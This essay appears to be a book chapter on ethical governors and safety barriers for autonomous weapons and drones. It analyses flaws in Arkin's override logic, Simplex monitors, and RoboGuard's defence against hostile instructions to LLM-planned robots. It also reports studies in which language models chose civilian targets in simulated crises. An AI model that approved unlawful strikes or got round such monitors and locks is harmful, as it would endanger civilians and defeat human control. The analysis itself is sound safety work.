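| Origin | Laws of war |
| Active | Yes |
| Brief description | Cultural proximity prohibition |
| Full description | Forbids attacks on cultural property, including buildings dedicated to religion, art or science |
| Logical form | Target discriminated AND target within proximity of cultural landmark |

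Another field classifies the constraint, for example under proportionality or military necessity, and helps order the constraints for processing. The descriptions are for people to read, but the governor tests the logical form, so a lawyer who approves the full description has not yet approved the rule the robot will follow. The description forbids attacks *on* cultural property, while the logical form blocks attacks *near* it, so somebody has to decide how many metres count as near.

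Another weakness of the logical form is that it blocks an attack only if the evidence generator has posted a statement that a landmark is nearby. If the cemetery is missing from the map and the sensors don't recognise it, the generator posts no such statement and the prohibition doesn't apply. As with the Kunduz gunship and its missing no-strike list, the safer rule is to block every attack unless the robot has checked a current map and found no protected site within range.

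### The active flag and the two keys

The governor stores constraints from the law of war in long-term memory, because they rarely change, and constraints from the rules of engagement in short-term memory, which planners fill for each mission. Two people must authorise any change to the long-term memory, a rule called "two-key" permission.

The "active" field lets planners switch a constraint on or off without deleting it, and it also marks operator overrides. A disabled constraint is easy to overlook. For example, a prohibition on attacking hospitals may remain in memory with its full legal text but have no effect because someone has set its "active" field to "no". An inspector should therefore check this field as well as the rules themselves, and the two-key requirement should cover both.

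An operator may also want to override the governor during a mission. Arkin and his colleagues would require separate messages from two authorised people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, and neither message could come from the robot. The system would show the operator each relevant prohibition, record the override, and notify military lawyers and international authorities. They add that it may be wiser to leave out this kind of override, so that the robot can only err by failing to fire. One person can stop an attack without first explaining why. This matches the default suggested earlier for the drone with the boundary lock, where either safeguard alone can stop the weapon.

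The published logic doesn't quite achieve this. The governor sets a variable, permission to fire, to true or false, and an override reverses that value through an "exclusive or" operation. Suppose the governor permits an attack and the operator uses the override to stop it. A few seconds later an ambulance pulls up beside the target, and the governor withdraws permission. If the override is still set, it reverses the refusal, and the weapon can fire. Arkin and colleagues also describe the stop as setting permission directly to false, which would avoid this problem, and an engineer should build that version. The stop needs its own signal that always takes precedence, and an override to allow firing needs a separate signal that requires two keys.

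### Enemies at a cemetery

Arkin's team tested the governor on a simulated drone that flew a fixed route in search of enemy troops, small convoys and tanks. The drone carried four Hellfire missiles and two 500-pound GBU-12 bombs, and could attack only inside two kill zones. The team programmed the controller to propose an attack on every enemy it identified, so that the governor would have attacks to check.

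In the first simulation, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery inside a kill zone. The controller proposes to attack them. The evidence generator records that the target is in the kill zone, that it is a group of soldiers, that the drone has identified it, and that it is near a cultural landmark. The last two statements together meet the conditions of the cultural prohibition, so the governor suppresses the attack without checking the obligations or estimating any harm.

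The scenario is based on a real event, reported by the Associated Press in September 2006, in which the US military declined to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral. The governor makes the same decision, but the simulation is easy because somebody had already entered the cemetery as a cultural landmark and written a rule about landmarks.

### A convoy between a hospital, an apartment block and a taxi

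The second simulation tests the harder part of the design. The drone identifies an enemy convoy with a hospital a short distance to the west, a heavily populated apartment block to the north and a stationary taxi to the south. No prohibition applies to the convoy itself, and the rules of engagement require the drone to engage enemy convoys, so the governor has to work out whether the drone can attack without causing excessive harm.

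It uses two tables. The first lists each weapon's estimated effects on a convoy of two to four vehicles. All its figures were made up for the demonstration.

| Weapon | Chance of destroying convoy | Radius of harm to combatants | Radius of harm to noncombatants | Radius of structural damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain gun | 2% | 0.5 ft | 1 ft | 0.5 ft |
| Hellfire missile | 20% | 10 ft | 20 ft | 10 ft |
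| GBU-12 bomb | 90% | 1,000 ft | 2,000 ft | 500 ft |

The second table, also hypothetical, sets how much harm to civilians and their property is acceptable for each level of "military necessity", a score from 1 to 5 for how important it is to destroy the target.

| Military necessity | No harm | Low harm | Medium harm | High harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
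| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

The governor starts with the most effective weapon, the GBU-12, and goes through the points from which the bomb would destroy the convoy. It discards any point from which the blast would damage the hospital, which a prohibition forbids. For each remaining point it estimates the deaths and the damage to buildings, a total labeled "carnage" in the program, and it keeps the point with the lowest total. If that total were too high for the necessity score, the governor would move to a less effective weapon and search again. If no weapon met the limit, it would suppress the attack.

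The convoy has a score of 2, which allows low harm but not medium harm. That rules out damaging the apartment block. The governor finds a release point from which the bomb damages neither building, though it may kill the people in the taxi. The governor counts this as low harm, and the drone bombs the convoy.

The table would have forbidden the same attack at a necessity score of 1 and allowed high harm at a score of 5, when only the separate prohibition would have protected the hospital. No such prohibition covered the people in the apartment block, so their safety depended on the score of 2, which Arkin's team assigned because the mission area contained no known high-priority targets. The team described the necessity as relatively low when setting up the mission but as moderate when explaining the attack, so even the designers didn't give the score a fixed meaning.

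The search also stops too early. Once it finds an acceptable release point for the GBU-12, it doesn't evaluate the Hellfire, which harms noncombatants within 20 feet instead of 2,000. The drone carries four Hellfires, each with a 20% chance of destroying the convoy. If their chances are independent, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%. A commander might well accept 59% instead of the GBU-12's 90% against a low-priority convoy if it spared the taxi. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in their choice of weapons to minimise harm to civilians, and a program that stops at the first acceptable weapon doesn't do that. The remedy is to search all the weapons before choosing one.

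An apartment block 600 feet from the explosion is outside the bomb's radius of structural damage, but the people in and around it are well within the radius of harm to noncombatants. An assessment that counts the block as spared because it is still standing may miss most of the casualties.

### When the drone has the wrong target

Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, note that Arkin's team assumed accurate target recognition in both simulations and supplied the information needed to identify the enemy as part of each scenario. Arkin believes that such recognition will eventually be possible, but the governor does not help achieve it.

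The arithmetic is the same as for the tanks in a town. Suppose 10,000 people live in an area and 1 in 100 is a combatant. Software that detects 95% of combatants flags 95 of the 100. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 9,900 civilians, that adds 99 people. Of the 194 people it flags, only 95, or about 49%, are combatants.

The mistake then affects the rest of the governor. For each of the 99 civilians, the evidence generator posts that it has identified an enemy, which triggers an obligation to attack. The harm estimate counts the person as a combatant, so the death isn't counted as civilian harm. The governor can therefore approve an unlawful killing even if every later step works as designed.

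The minimum certainty score should prevent this, but only if the score reflects how rare combatants are. Suppose the developers trained and tested the software on equal numbers of combatants and civilians. If 95% of combatants and 1% of civilians trigger an alarm, 95 of every 96 alarms are correct, so the software reports a certainty of 99% and passes a threshold of, say, 95%. In the area described above, the same alarm has only a 49% chance of being correct.

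Arkin's argument that a robot can risk waiting helps here. If the drone takes a second look with another sensor that has the same error rates, and the two sensors make mistakes independently, both sensors would flag about 90 combatants and one civilian, so nearly 99% of the people flagged twice would be combatants. However, a farmer with a rifle looks like a fighter to both sensors, and would to a third. A second look corrects errors from poor light or a bad angle but does little about people who resemble combatants.

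### Can a five-by-four table stand for proportionality?

The harm table has some merits. A lawyer can read it in a minute and object to a particular cell. Its limits stay the same through a long night, and the commander can't quietly relax them after losing friends. The values are also reasonable placeholders for showing that software can apply such a judgement, which is all that Arkin's team claimed for them.

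The table doesn't make the judgement, though. Somebody has to decide that this convoy is worth a 2 and that the people in a taxi count as low harm, and those decisions mostly determine the result. A table of a hundred rows would have the same problem. The score is also set for the mission area, so it doesn't change if the convoy turns out to be carrying food or retreating. Nallur's (2020) survey of such systems, *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, concludes that no known ethical governor could work out whether a response is proportionate.

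The table is also applied to each attack separately. If thirty convoys pass through the area in a month, and attacking each one kills two civilians in a taxi, the table permits all thirty attacks. A human commander who had seen sixty civilians die for a series of low-priority targets might begin to question whether the attacks justified the deaths.

It may be most sensible to use the table as a cap. The robot should hold fire whenever the table forbids an attack, but when the table permits one, a person still has to decide whether that particular attack is worth the expected harm at that moment. This would be better than having no cap, but it would make the weapon semi-autonomous, and Arkin wanted the governor for fully autonomous weapons.

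### Arkin's replies and his critics' answers

One of Arkin's replies is to limit where the robot fights. Submarines, combat aircraft and air-defence radars are easier to recognise than insurgents, and few civilians are near them. Critics largely accept that these targets are easier to recognise, but answer that even a warship can stop being a lawful target. For example, a ship holed below the waterline, whose whole crew is struggling to keep it afloat, may look the same on radar as one that is ready to fight.

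Arkin also suggests letting a human monitor the robot's reasoning and step in. This gives up some of the speed and independence from radio links that make armed forces want autonomous weapons. Another version would have the robot call a human only in difficult cases. Critics point out that recognising a difficult case takes much the same judgement as resolving it. For example, a drone that has mistaken a wedding for a meeting of insurgents would not classify the case as difficult, so it would not call a human.

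Arkin's most important reply is that if robots would kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, we should prefer them even though they make mistakes. Critics object that we demand full compliance from soldiers and punish those who fall short. An army can't excuse negligently killing two civilians for every ten combatants by pointing out that other armies kill three. The two sides disagree about whether the number of deaths is all that counts. If it is, Arkin has the better argument in principle, but he would still have to show that a governed robot kills fewer civilians than soldiers in the same place with the same mission. Simulations can't show that when the drone in them already knows who the enemy is.

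The philosopher Robert Sparrow raises a different objection, that using fully autonomous weapons is wrong because nobody could fairly be blamed for their war crimes. In response, Arkin and colleagues built a "responsibility advisor". The operator logs in with a military identification number and the date of their last training, and selects a mission. The program then displays each obligation to use force, along with news reports of similar cases, and any prohibitions that have changed since the training. The operator has to accept them one by one and finally type their name. This makes it clear who authorised the mission, but gives that person no more influence over what the robot recognises. In the only test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user, so it showed only that the screens appeared as intended. Operators could also type their names without understanding much of what they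 had accepted, as people may do with software licences.

Some critics would reject even a governor that never made a mistake, so better sensors or rules would not answer their objection. They hold that a decision to kill someone must express respect for that person's humanity, and that sending a machine to choose whom to kill does not.

### Governors for other robots

Later researchers have mostly put governors in robots that do not carry weapons, and Dennis and Fisher describe several. Arkin helped adapt his design for patients with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles, which leads caregivers to misread them. The governor monitors patient and caregiver for signs of trouble, such as raised voices, and if it detects any, a robot intervenes with a remark or a gesture. GenEth, by Michael and Susan Anderson, learns its rules from ethicists' answers to particular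 dilemmas. One version chooses among six actions for a care robot, such as recharging itself or reminding a patient to take medicine, by comparing them on eight ethical features.

Alan Winfield's group in Bristol built robots with a "consequence engine", which simulates the results of every available action before the robot acts. In their experiment, a robot tries to reach a goal while other small robots, playing the part of humans, head towards a hole. The robot normally avoids collisions, but if the simulation predicts that a "human" will fall in, it moves into that human's path to divert it, because a collision is less harmful than a fall. It succeeded every time with one human, but with two it rescued at least one in about 58% of runs and both in 9%.

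Arkin's governor can only modify or suppress a proposed attack, whereas the consequence engine can make the robot do something its ordinary task would not require. That is useful for a robot near a hole, but on an armed drone, a component that could start an action to prevent harm would be much more dangerous than one that could only block attacks.

Nallur mentions a related weakness in a later Bristol robot that followed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. Its priorities were numbers in the code, and a small mistake, even one the compiler would accept, could reverse them.

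### Proving what a governor will do

Model checking uses one program to follow every path another program can take and check whether a stated property holds on each. It covers all the situations the program may face, as long as their number is finite, whereas testing covers only some of them.

Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015), in *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, applied model checking to a consequence engine. They rebuilt the experiment on a five-by-five grid with a hole in the middle, a robot and two humans. At each step, each human had a 50% chance of moving towards the hole. The checker proved that the robot always reached its goal. It couldn't prove that both humans were safe. The first human never fell in, but the second had about a 72% chance of falling in, because the robot's first move left the hole between the robot and that human.

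The researchers then checked the engine by itself. They gave it four abstract actions, each of which could lead to any combination of four bad outcomes: a human in the hole, the robot in the hole, a human in a collision, and the robot in a collision. That makes 16 combinations for each action and 16⁴, or 65,536, for all four. The checker tried them all and proved that the engine chose an action that put a human in the hole only if every other action did too.

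The proof showed that the engine always applied its priorities correctly, but a human could still fall into the hole most of the time. Dennis and colleagues note that the engine depends on the quality of its simulator, evaluates only one action ahead, and has its priorities set from outside. Nallur adds that model checking suits situations that the designers foresaw, but battlefields also produce situations they did not foresee.

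An engineer could still usefully prove, for example, that no sequence of events lets Arkin's governor fire the weapon while an active prohibition applies, unless two people have authorised it. A model checker could not prove that the blackboard lists every hospital, but it would find the faulty override described above, because it would try the sequence in which the operator stops the weapon and the governor then withdraws permission.

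Researchers continue to develop this approach. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) includes verified programs for a smart home, a robot that sees a person approaching a hazard, and an unmanned aircraft low on fuel. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026) recommends the approach for the part of a robot that makes the main decisions. The checker examines the same code that the robot will run, but beforehand, so checking doesn't slow the robot down.

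*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes another approach, which keeps the rules outside the robot's own program. Designers write social, legal and ethical rules as a formal model, and separate enforcement software uses the model to steer the robot while it runs. The designers can then change the rules without rebuilding the robot. On a weapon, rules that are easy to change would need a safeguard like Arkin's two keys.

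Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, come closest to Arkin's original purpose. They propose registering each AI system to a legally responsible person and checking its actions against machine-readable legal documents as it runs. In defence, the mission plan would be one of these documents, with the rules of engagement written as clauses that the system checks before acting. Some engagements would need the approval of several officers. A clause could also refer to the law in force at that moment, so an update could take effect during a mission. The proposal is mostly a design so far. Blycha and colleagues list testing it in practice among the open questions and leave its application to lethal weapons to a later paper.

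### Learned classifiers and language models as governors

Arkin's team wrote every rule by hand. Newer systems often use a model trained on data for part of the work. The model can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, but its mistakes are harder to predict.

Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, trained a small language model on descriptions of acceptable and unacceptable everyday behaviour, then used it to supervise a simulated robot arm. The model reads a description of the arm's task and estimates the probability that it is unsafe. The governor combines this with two measures of how the model divides its probability between "safe" and "unsafe":

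*risk* = 0.6 × (probability of "unsafe") + 0.2 × (1 − the larger of the two probabilities) + 0.2 × (variance of the two probabilities)

If the risk reaches a set threshold, the arm moves to a safe position. The model caught 866 unsafe cases but missed 419, or about a third. It also wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable cases. As training went on, its errors fell on the training examples but rose on new ones, a sign that it was memorising.

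Even when the model rates a task as certainly unsafe, the formula gives a risk of no more than 0.7. If an engineer assumed that the scale ran to 1 and set the threshold at 0.8, the governor would never intervene. The governor also checks only the description of the task, so it wouldn't detect a child who walked up to the arm.

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes RoboGuard, a system for robots whose plans come from a large language model, which a hostile user may be able to trick. A second language model is given general rules such as "do not harm people" and a map of the robot's surroundings, but not the user's instructions. It turns the general rules into precise logical rules for that place, such as a ban on entering a certain area. A conventional program then checks the robot's plan against those rules and replaces it if it breaks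 one. In simulations with hostile instructions, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92% to under 3%. It rose to about 5% when the attackers could see the internal state of both the guardrail and the map. The robot still completed all its harmless tasks.

Ravichandran and colleagues also prove that the final plan always satisfies the logical rules. The proof doesn't cover whether the language model wrote the right rules or whether the map was correct. Most failures came from rules the language model missed, for instance when it had to infer that a hammer can be a weapon. Arkin's governor has the same limitation, but a person wrote its rules and a lawyer could read them before the mission. RoboGuard writes new rules as the surroundings change, so a lawyer can't check them in time.

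Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, tested how well language models apply the law of war by having three of them act as countries in 90 simulated crises. All three chose some civilian targets. One averaged 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation and another 0.9. Unlike Arkin's table, the models became more permissive as a crisis went on. The average score for the expected civilian casualties they accepted rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones.

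*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 136 scenarios drawn from real conflicts since 1945, with legal dilemmas such as human shields and military targets beside protected buildings. When a legal constraint applied, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave lawful recommendations 92% of the time, and a small model did so only 31% of the time. Disproportionate force accounted for 38% of the violations. The cases were deliberately hard, so these rates don't carry over to ordinary missions, and newer models may do better. The small models matter more for drones, which may have to run their software on limited onboard computers. *WARBENCH* also found that compressing models to fit such computers made them perform much worse, while having them reason explicitly before answering reduced violations.

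In both studies the models recommended actions, and a model that checks someone else's proposal might do better or worse. Until someone measures that, it would be safer to let a language model on a weapon add reasons to hold fire but never remove one. For example, it could block an attack if it recognized a wedding that the hand-written rules had no term for, but the prohibition on attacking a hospital would stand even if the model classified the hospital as having lost its protection.

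## Simple barriers: monitors, boundaries, timers and locks

Some barriers prevent accidents without any rules about hospitals or civilians. In October 1944 a torpedo that the submarine USS Tang had fired at a Japanese ship circled back and sank the submarine. Many later torpedoes carry a device that shuts them down if they turn too far off course. Because the device measures only heading, engineers can test it on every heading the torpedo could take, but it would not stop the torpedo from sinking a hospital ship.

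A monitor, boundary, timer or lock uses one or two measurements, and engineers can check nearly everything it will do with them. The ethical governor covers far more situations, but it depends on far more information, and nobody can check all of it.

### A complex controller with a simple backup

Simplex is a widely used design for putting a simple barrier around a complicated machine. A *complex controller* does the ordinary work, such as flying a drone through a valley, and may be a neural network that nobody fully understands. A *safety controller* can do much less, perhaps only brake and turn back. A *decision module* checks each command from the complex controller and either passes it on or switches to the safety controller. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car, with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

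Both controllers receive the sensor data and compute commands continuously, so the backup is always ready. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a version for drones. The safety controller performs worse than the complex one but is simple enough for engineers to test exhaustively, and they don't have to prove anything about the complex controller.

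The system has to switch to the safety controller while that controller can still prevent a violation. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as *admissible* if it satisfies every safety limit, and *recoverable* if the safety controller can keep the system within those limits from that state onward. A drone ten metres inside its boundary and flying outward at 30 metres per second is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one, because it can't stop in ten metres. A common rule is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the most the state could change between two checks, and to switch as soon as the system leaves the smaller set.

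Engineers disagree about how much of a safety system they must verify before using it. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes one school that verifies the backup safety controller, the monitor and the switch in advance, and another that accepts an unverified backup and checks its plans during operation. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues took the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). Their system accepts a new command only if the backup could still keep the system safe afterward. Otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed the check. In simulation, this kept groups of F-16s from colliding even though the neural networks flying them occasionally gave unsafe commands.

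Checking plans in flight takes computing power that a small drone may lack. Conditions worked out in advance need little computing power to check, but *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that they can be too strict, and then the backup takes over unnecessarily.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly, and that the original design protects only against faults in the complex controller. One crash can stop all three if they share a processor, and a false signal can mislead them all if they rely on the same satellite-navigation receiver.

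It is easier to provide a backup for firing than for flying, because the safety controller only has to keep the firing circuit open. The backup can always prevent the attack until the drone releases a bomb. After that, it can't stop the attack unless the bomb itself can abort.

### Pulling fighter aircraft away from the ground

The main success of this approach in service is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force has flown on F-16s since 2014. It can be read as a Simplex design in which the pilot is the complex controller. Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented, fixated on a target or unconscious. Such crashes account for 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics quoted in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS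 to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reports that a pilot who blacks out under high acceleration is incapacitated for an average of 12 seconds and needs another 15 to recover. A jet descending at 200 metres per second would lose 5,400 metres in those 27 seconds.

The system relies on satellite navigation and a stored map of the terrain, according to AFRL, the Air Force laboratory that helped develop it. It uses the map and the aircraft's position and performance to predict whether the jet is about to hit the ground. If so, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. If a jet is diving at 45 degrees and a constant 250 metres per second, the pull-up takes about 450 metres of height, and a second spent rolling upright first takes nearly 180 more. Over flat ground, the jet can therefore no longer recover once it is lower than roughly 630 metres.

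The system takes over only at the last instant, when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. If it stepped in earlier, say at 1,500 metres, it would keep interrupting fighter pilots, who dive at the ground on purpose, and they would soon switch it off. The developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not impeding the pilot. Air Combat Command describes the requirement as activating only when necessary to prevent a ground collision. Pilots can also override the system.

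The US Navy tested a related system for its older F/A-18 Hornets between 2023 and 2025. *Test Squadrons Prove ATAWS Ready for Legacy Hornet Fleet* (Briggs, 2026) explains that the system first gives visual and audible warnings and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond. One squadron flew 16 flights over desert and mountains just to look for false warnings and recoveries. Two other phases added 48 flights, and pilots made low-angle strafing runs during the tests. The team found only minor anomalies across 177 test points, and none required a design change. The older Hornet has manual throttles, so the system can't adjust engine power during a recovery.

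The latest count comes from the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch, who said the ground collision avoidance system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported her figures on December 2, 2026, along with her announcement that Israel would install the system on its own F-16s. The same figures appear on a Lockheed Martin page that still describes installations planned for 2020 as upcoming, so they may be out of date. They also leave out other aircraft, such as the three F-22s that the Air Force counted in 2022 along with 12 F-16s, as The Aviationist reported. Lockheed Martin considered only one of the three F-22 cases a definite save, according to The Mobility Forum's *SOFTWARE SAVES LIVES* (2022). Whether a recovery counts as a save depends on what the pilot would have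 done without the system, which nobody can observe.

Pilots resisted the system at first because they didn't want to give up control and feared nuisance alerts, according to Service to America Medals, an awards programme for US civil servants. The first save came within weeks of installation and changed many minds. In September 2026, Aviation Week reported that the Navy would begin installing the system on its newer jets too. NASA has been extending the approach to aircraft that fly with neither a pilot nor a control link.

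This record is strong evidence that a simple monitor can safely overrule a much more capable controller. But the monitor steers aircraft away from mountains, which don't move and which every pilot wants to avoid. A weapon's boundary may depend on a front line that moved hours earlier, and the crew may want the weapon to cross it.

### How far before the line a drone must react

A drone that waits until it reaches a boundary before braking will cross it. The distance at which it must react is

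*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) + *e*

where *v* is its speed toward the line, *t* the delay before braking starts, *a* its braking deceleration and *e* the largest position error. Take a drone flying at 30 metres per second, with a delay of half a second, braking of 5 m/s² and a position error of 20 metres. It travels 15 metres before it starts to brake and another 90 while braking. Adding the 20 metres of error, it must react 125 metres before the line.

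Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so at 60 metres per second the same drone needs 30 + 360 + 20 = 410 metres. In the ten-by-five-kilometre rectangle from the first section, a 125-metre margin along every edge takes up about 7% of the area, and a 410-metre margin about 23%. A commander who wants a fast drone to use the whole rectangle must accept slower flight near the edges.

The formula assumes the drone keeps a constant speed during the delay. A faulty complex controller might instead be accelerating the drone toward the line at 5 m/s². After half a second, the drone would have covered 15.6 metres and reached 32.5 metres per second, and would need another 105.6 metres to stop. Adding the position error brings the total to about 141 metres. An engineer who doesn't trust the controller should use this figure.

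If the receiver's position error is within 20 metres only 95% of the time, a margin that allows for 20 metres of error will sometimes be too small, and the drone will cross the line even when everything works. No margin is wide enough against an enemy who broadcasts false navigation signals, because the resulting error can be many kilometres.

A limit on firing needs a different calculation, because a bomb keeps moving forward after the drone releases it. Ignoring air resistance, a bomb released from a height of 100 metres falls for about 4.5 seconds. If the drone is flying level at 30 metres per second, the bomb lands about 135 metres ahead of the release point. Allowing another 15 metres for the delay, 20 for position error and 50 for the blast radius brings the total to 220 metres, so the lock must open the firing circuit that far before the line.

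### Where to put the block

An engineer can put a block at several points between the mission plan and the explosive.

| Place | Information available there | How someone can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Mission planner | The whole mission, including map, route, targets and fuel | Load a new plan, possibly by radio during flight |
| Fire-control software | The proposed target, aim point and munition | Update the weapon's software |
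| Separate processor | A few measurements, such as position, time and shots fired | Reprogram it, ideally only through a port on the ground |
| Physical break in the firing circuit | Almost none; a pin, switch or relay is either open or closed | Rewire it by hand |

The planner has the most information, so it can avoid problems early, for example by choosing a route that never approaches a hospital. But a fault at a later stage can bypass its decisions. Arkin's governor would belong in the fire-control software, which designers will want to update often.

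A good safeguard for the drone in the rectangle is a small, separate processor with its own clock and navigation receiver, which holds a relay closed only while the drone is inside. The relay should need power to stay closed, so that a dead battery or broken wire leaves the weapon safe. The fire-control software must be unable to close the relay. An inspector should trace every electrical path to the detonator, because a path that bypasses the relay makes it useless.

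Artillery fuzes have long used physical blocks of this kind. A typical fuze arms only after it has undergone both the acceleration of firing and the spin of a shell in flight. This lets it detect that the gun has been fired, though it can't identify a target. Dropping the shell in a depot jolts it without spinning it, so the fuze stays unarmed.

### Timers, counters and self-destruction

Timers and shot counters are simple, so most of their failures come from implementation details. Suppose a software timer disarms a drone after 15 minutes, but the drone's computer restarts at minute 14. If the timer starts again from zero, the drone stays armed until minute 29. The timer should run on its own power or store its starting time in memory that survives a restart, and the drone should disarm if that time is missing.

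A shot counter can count either release orders or bombs that have left the drone. If it counts bombs that have left and the sensor that detects them breaks, the drone can keep releasing bombs past the limit. If it counts orders, a bomb that sticks to its rack uses up one of the permitted shots. Counting orders is safer because the error leaves the drone with too few shots.

A self-destruct device destroys a weapon that has missed or gone astray. Some anti-aircraft shells explode in the air when a tracer burns out, so that they don't land on the town they are defending. The choice is harder for a drone, because blowing it up keeps it from the enemy but can scatter fragments over a street, while disarming it leaves explosives on the ground for someone to find. Experience with self-destructing mines shows that many devices can fail even when a treaty limits the failure rate. A self-destruct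 charge also adds an explosive that must not go off while soldiers are handling the drone, so it needs its own lock.

### Coded locks and the two ways to fail

American nuclear weapons carry coded locks called permissive action links, which prevent arming until someone enters the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for US nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, partly because allied troops might seize a weapon or a local commander might use one without permission. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. If a lock uses a six-digit code and allows ten tries, a thief who guesses at random has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it.

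A nuclear weapon should never fire without permission and should always fire when a legitimate order comes. American weapons specialists call this the always/never problem. Suppose each of three switches closes by mistake in one situation in 1,000 and fails to close on command one time in 100, and all these failures are independent. The designer can wire the switches in several ways.

| Arrangement | Fires without permission | Fails to fire when ordered |
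|---|---|---|
| One switch | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| All three must close | 1 in 1 billion | About 3 in 100 |
| Any one is enough | About 3 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| Any two are enough | About 3 in 1 million | About 3 in 10,000 |

Requiring any two of the three switches improves on a single switch in both respects, so engineering can partly resolve the conflict between "always" and "never". But the figures assume that the switches fail independently, and a stolen code that closes all three defeats every arrangement.

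Organisations also disagree about whether it is worse for a weapon to fire without authorisation or to fail to fire when ordered. Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer, wrote that the Air Force kept the unlock code for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros for years so that the code wouldn't delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this. British missile submarines don't need a code from London, because an attack could destroy the government before it sent one. For a conventional drone, preventing unauthorised firing should usually take priority, since failing to fire rarely leaves a country undefended.

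Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed coded keys for autonomous weapons. The weapon would build each key from sensor data, including the time and the target's identity, location and behaviour. The key would trigger one of 14 switching rules, which include blocking a forbidden attack, asking an operator to carry out the attack, disarming after a breakdown and obeying a ceasefire timetable. If a key triggered more than one rule, the weapon would wait for another key and then cancel the actions it had not yet taken.

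The ceasefire rule is useful and needs little more than a clock. A nuclear code is effective because it comes from a person outside the weapon. Under the rest of this scheme, the weapon produces its own key, so a drone that mistakes a farmer for a fighter would produce the key for attacking him. Two of the rules also conflict, because one disarms a weapon that can no longer move and the other destroys it. A crashed drone could trigger both rules and end up neither disarmed nor destroyed.

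### What to do when the link is cut

A drone needs a rule for deciding when it has lost contact with its operator. If it flies at 30 metres per second and waits five seconds for a signal, it covers 150 metres without supervision. If it waits only half a second, it will treat the link as lost whenever a hill briefly blocks the radio. The designer has four main options for what the drone does after the wait.

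If a drone flies home when jamming cuts its control link, the crew gets it back and it stops approaching the enemy. DJI, the Chinese manufacturer of most of the world's consumer drones, says it was the first to build in this feature. But a returning drone can lead the enemy to its crew, and the jamming may also have blocked its satellite navigation. An armed drone that lands beside the crew is dangerous if its fuze is damaged.

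A drone that loses its link can **circle** and wait for the link to return, which may happen when the drone leaves a radio shadow or the jammer stops. Circling burns fuel and makes the drone an easy target, and the drone eventually has to do something else.

The drone can disarm itself while it returns or circles, and it then cannot attack by mistake unless the lock fails. But any enemy with a jammer can then switch the weapon off.

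If a drone continues its attack after losing its link, the enemy has less reason to jam it, but nobody can call the attack off. Continuing is easier to defend if a person has already picked the particular vehicle than if the drone is still searching. Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, found that people set the flight time, area and target category of loitering weapons in advance. Those limits still work without a link, but the people who set them can't know whether a school bus will arrive later.

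The war in Ukraine has pushed designers toward drones that continue their mission after losing their radio link. In May 2023 Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a London think tank, estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month, with Russian electronic warfare a major cause. A drone that aborted its mission whenever it lost its link would have been little use near the front. Some newer drones let the operator mark a target on the screen, and software then steers the last few hundred metres without the radio. A person still chooses the target, but the software can switch to another vehicle if smoke or trees hide the first.

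Both sides have also used drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't disrupt. This is better for human control because the operator can watch and abort until impact, but the cable limits range and can snag. Russia's long-range Shahed drones typically fly to stored coordinates without an operator. Ukraine has sent some off course with false navigation signals, and a number have strayed into Belarus. A drone that keeps flying without a link or reliable position data may therefore explode somewhere neither side intended.

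The designer can combine these options. A drone still searching for a target should disarm as soon as it loses the link, circle briefly and then return. If the operator has already marked a vehicle, the drone might continue for up to ten seconds, enough to cover the last 300 metres at 30 metres per second, and then disarm if it hasn't struck. A jammer could still stop many attacks, and an army losing thousands of drones a month may not accept that.

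### DJI removes its no-fly zones

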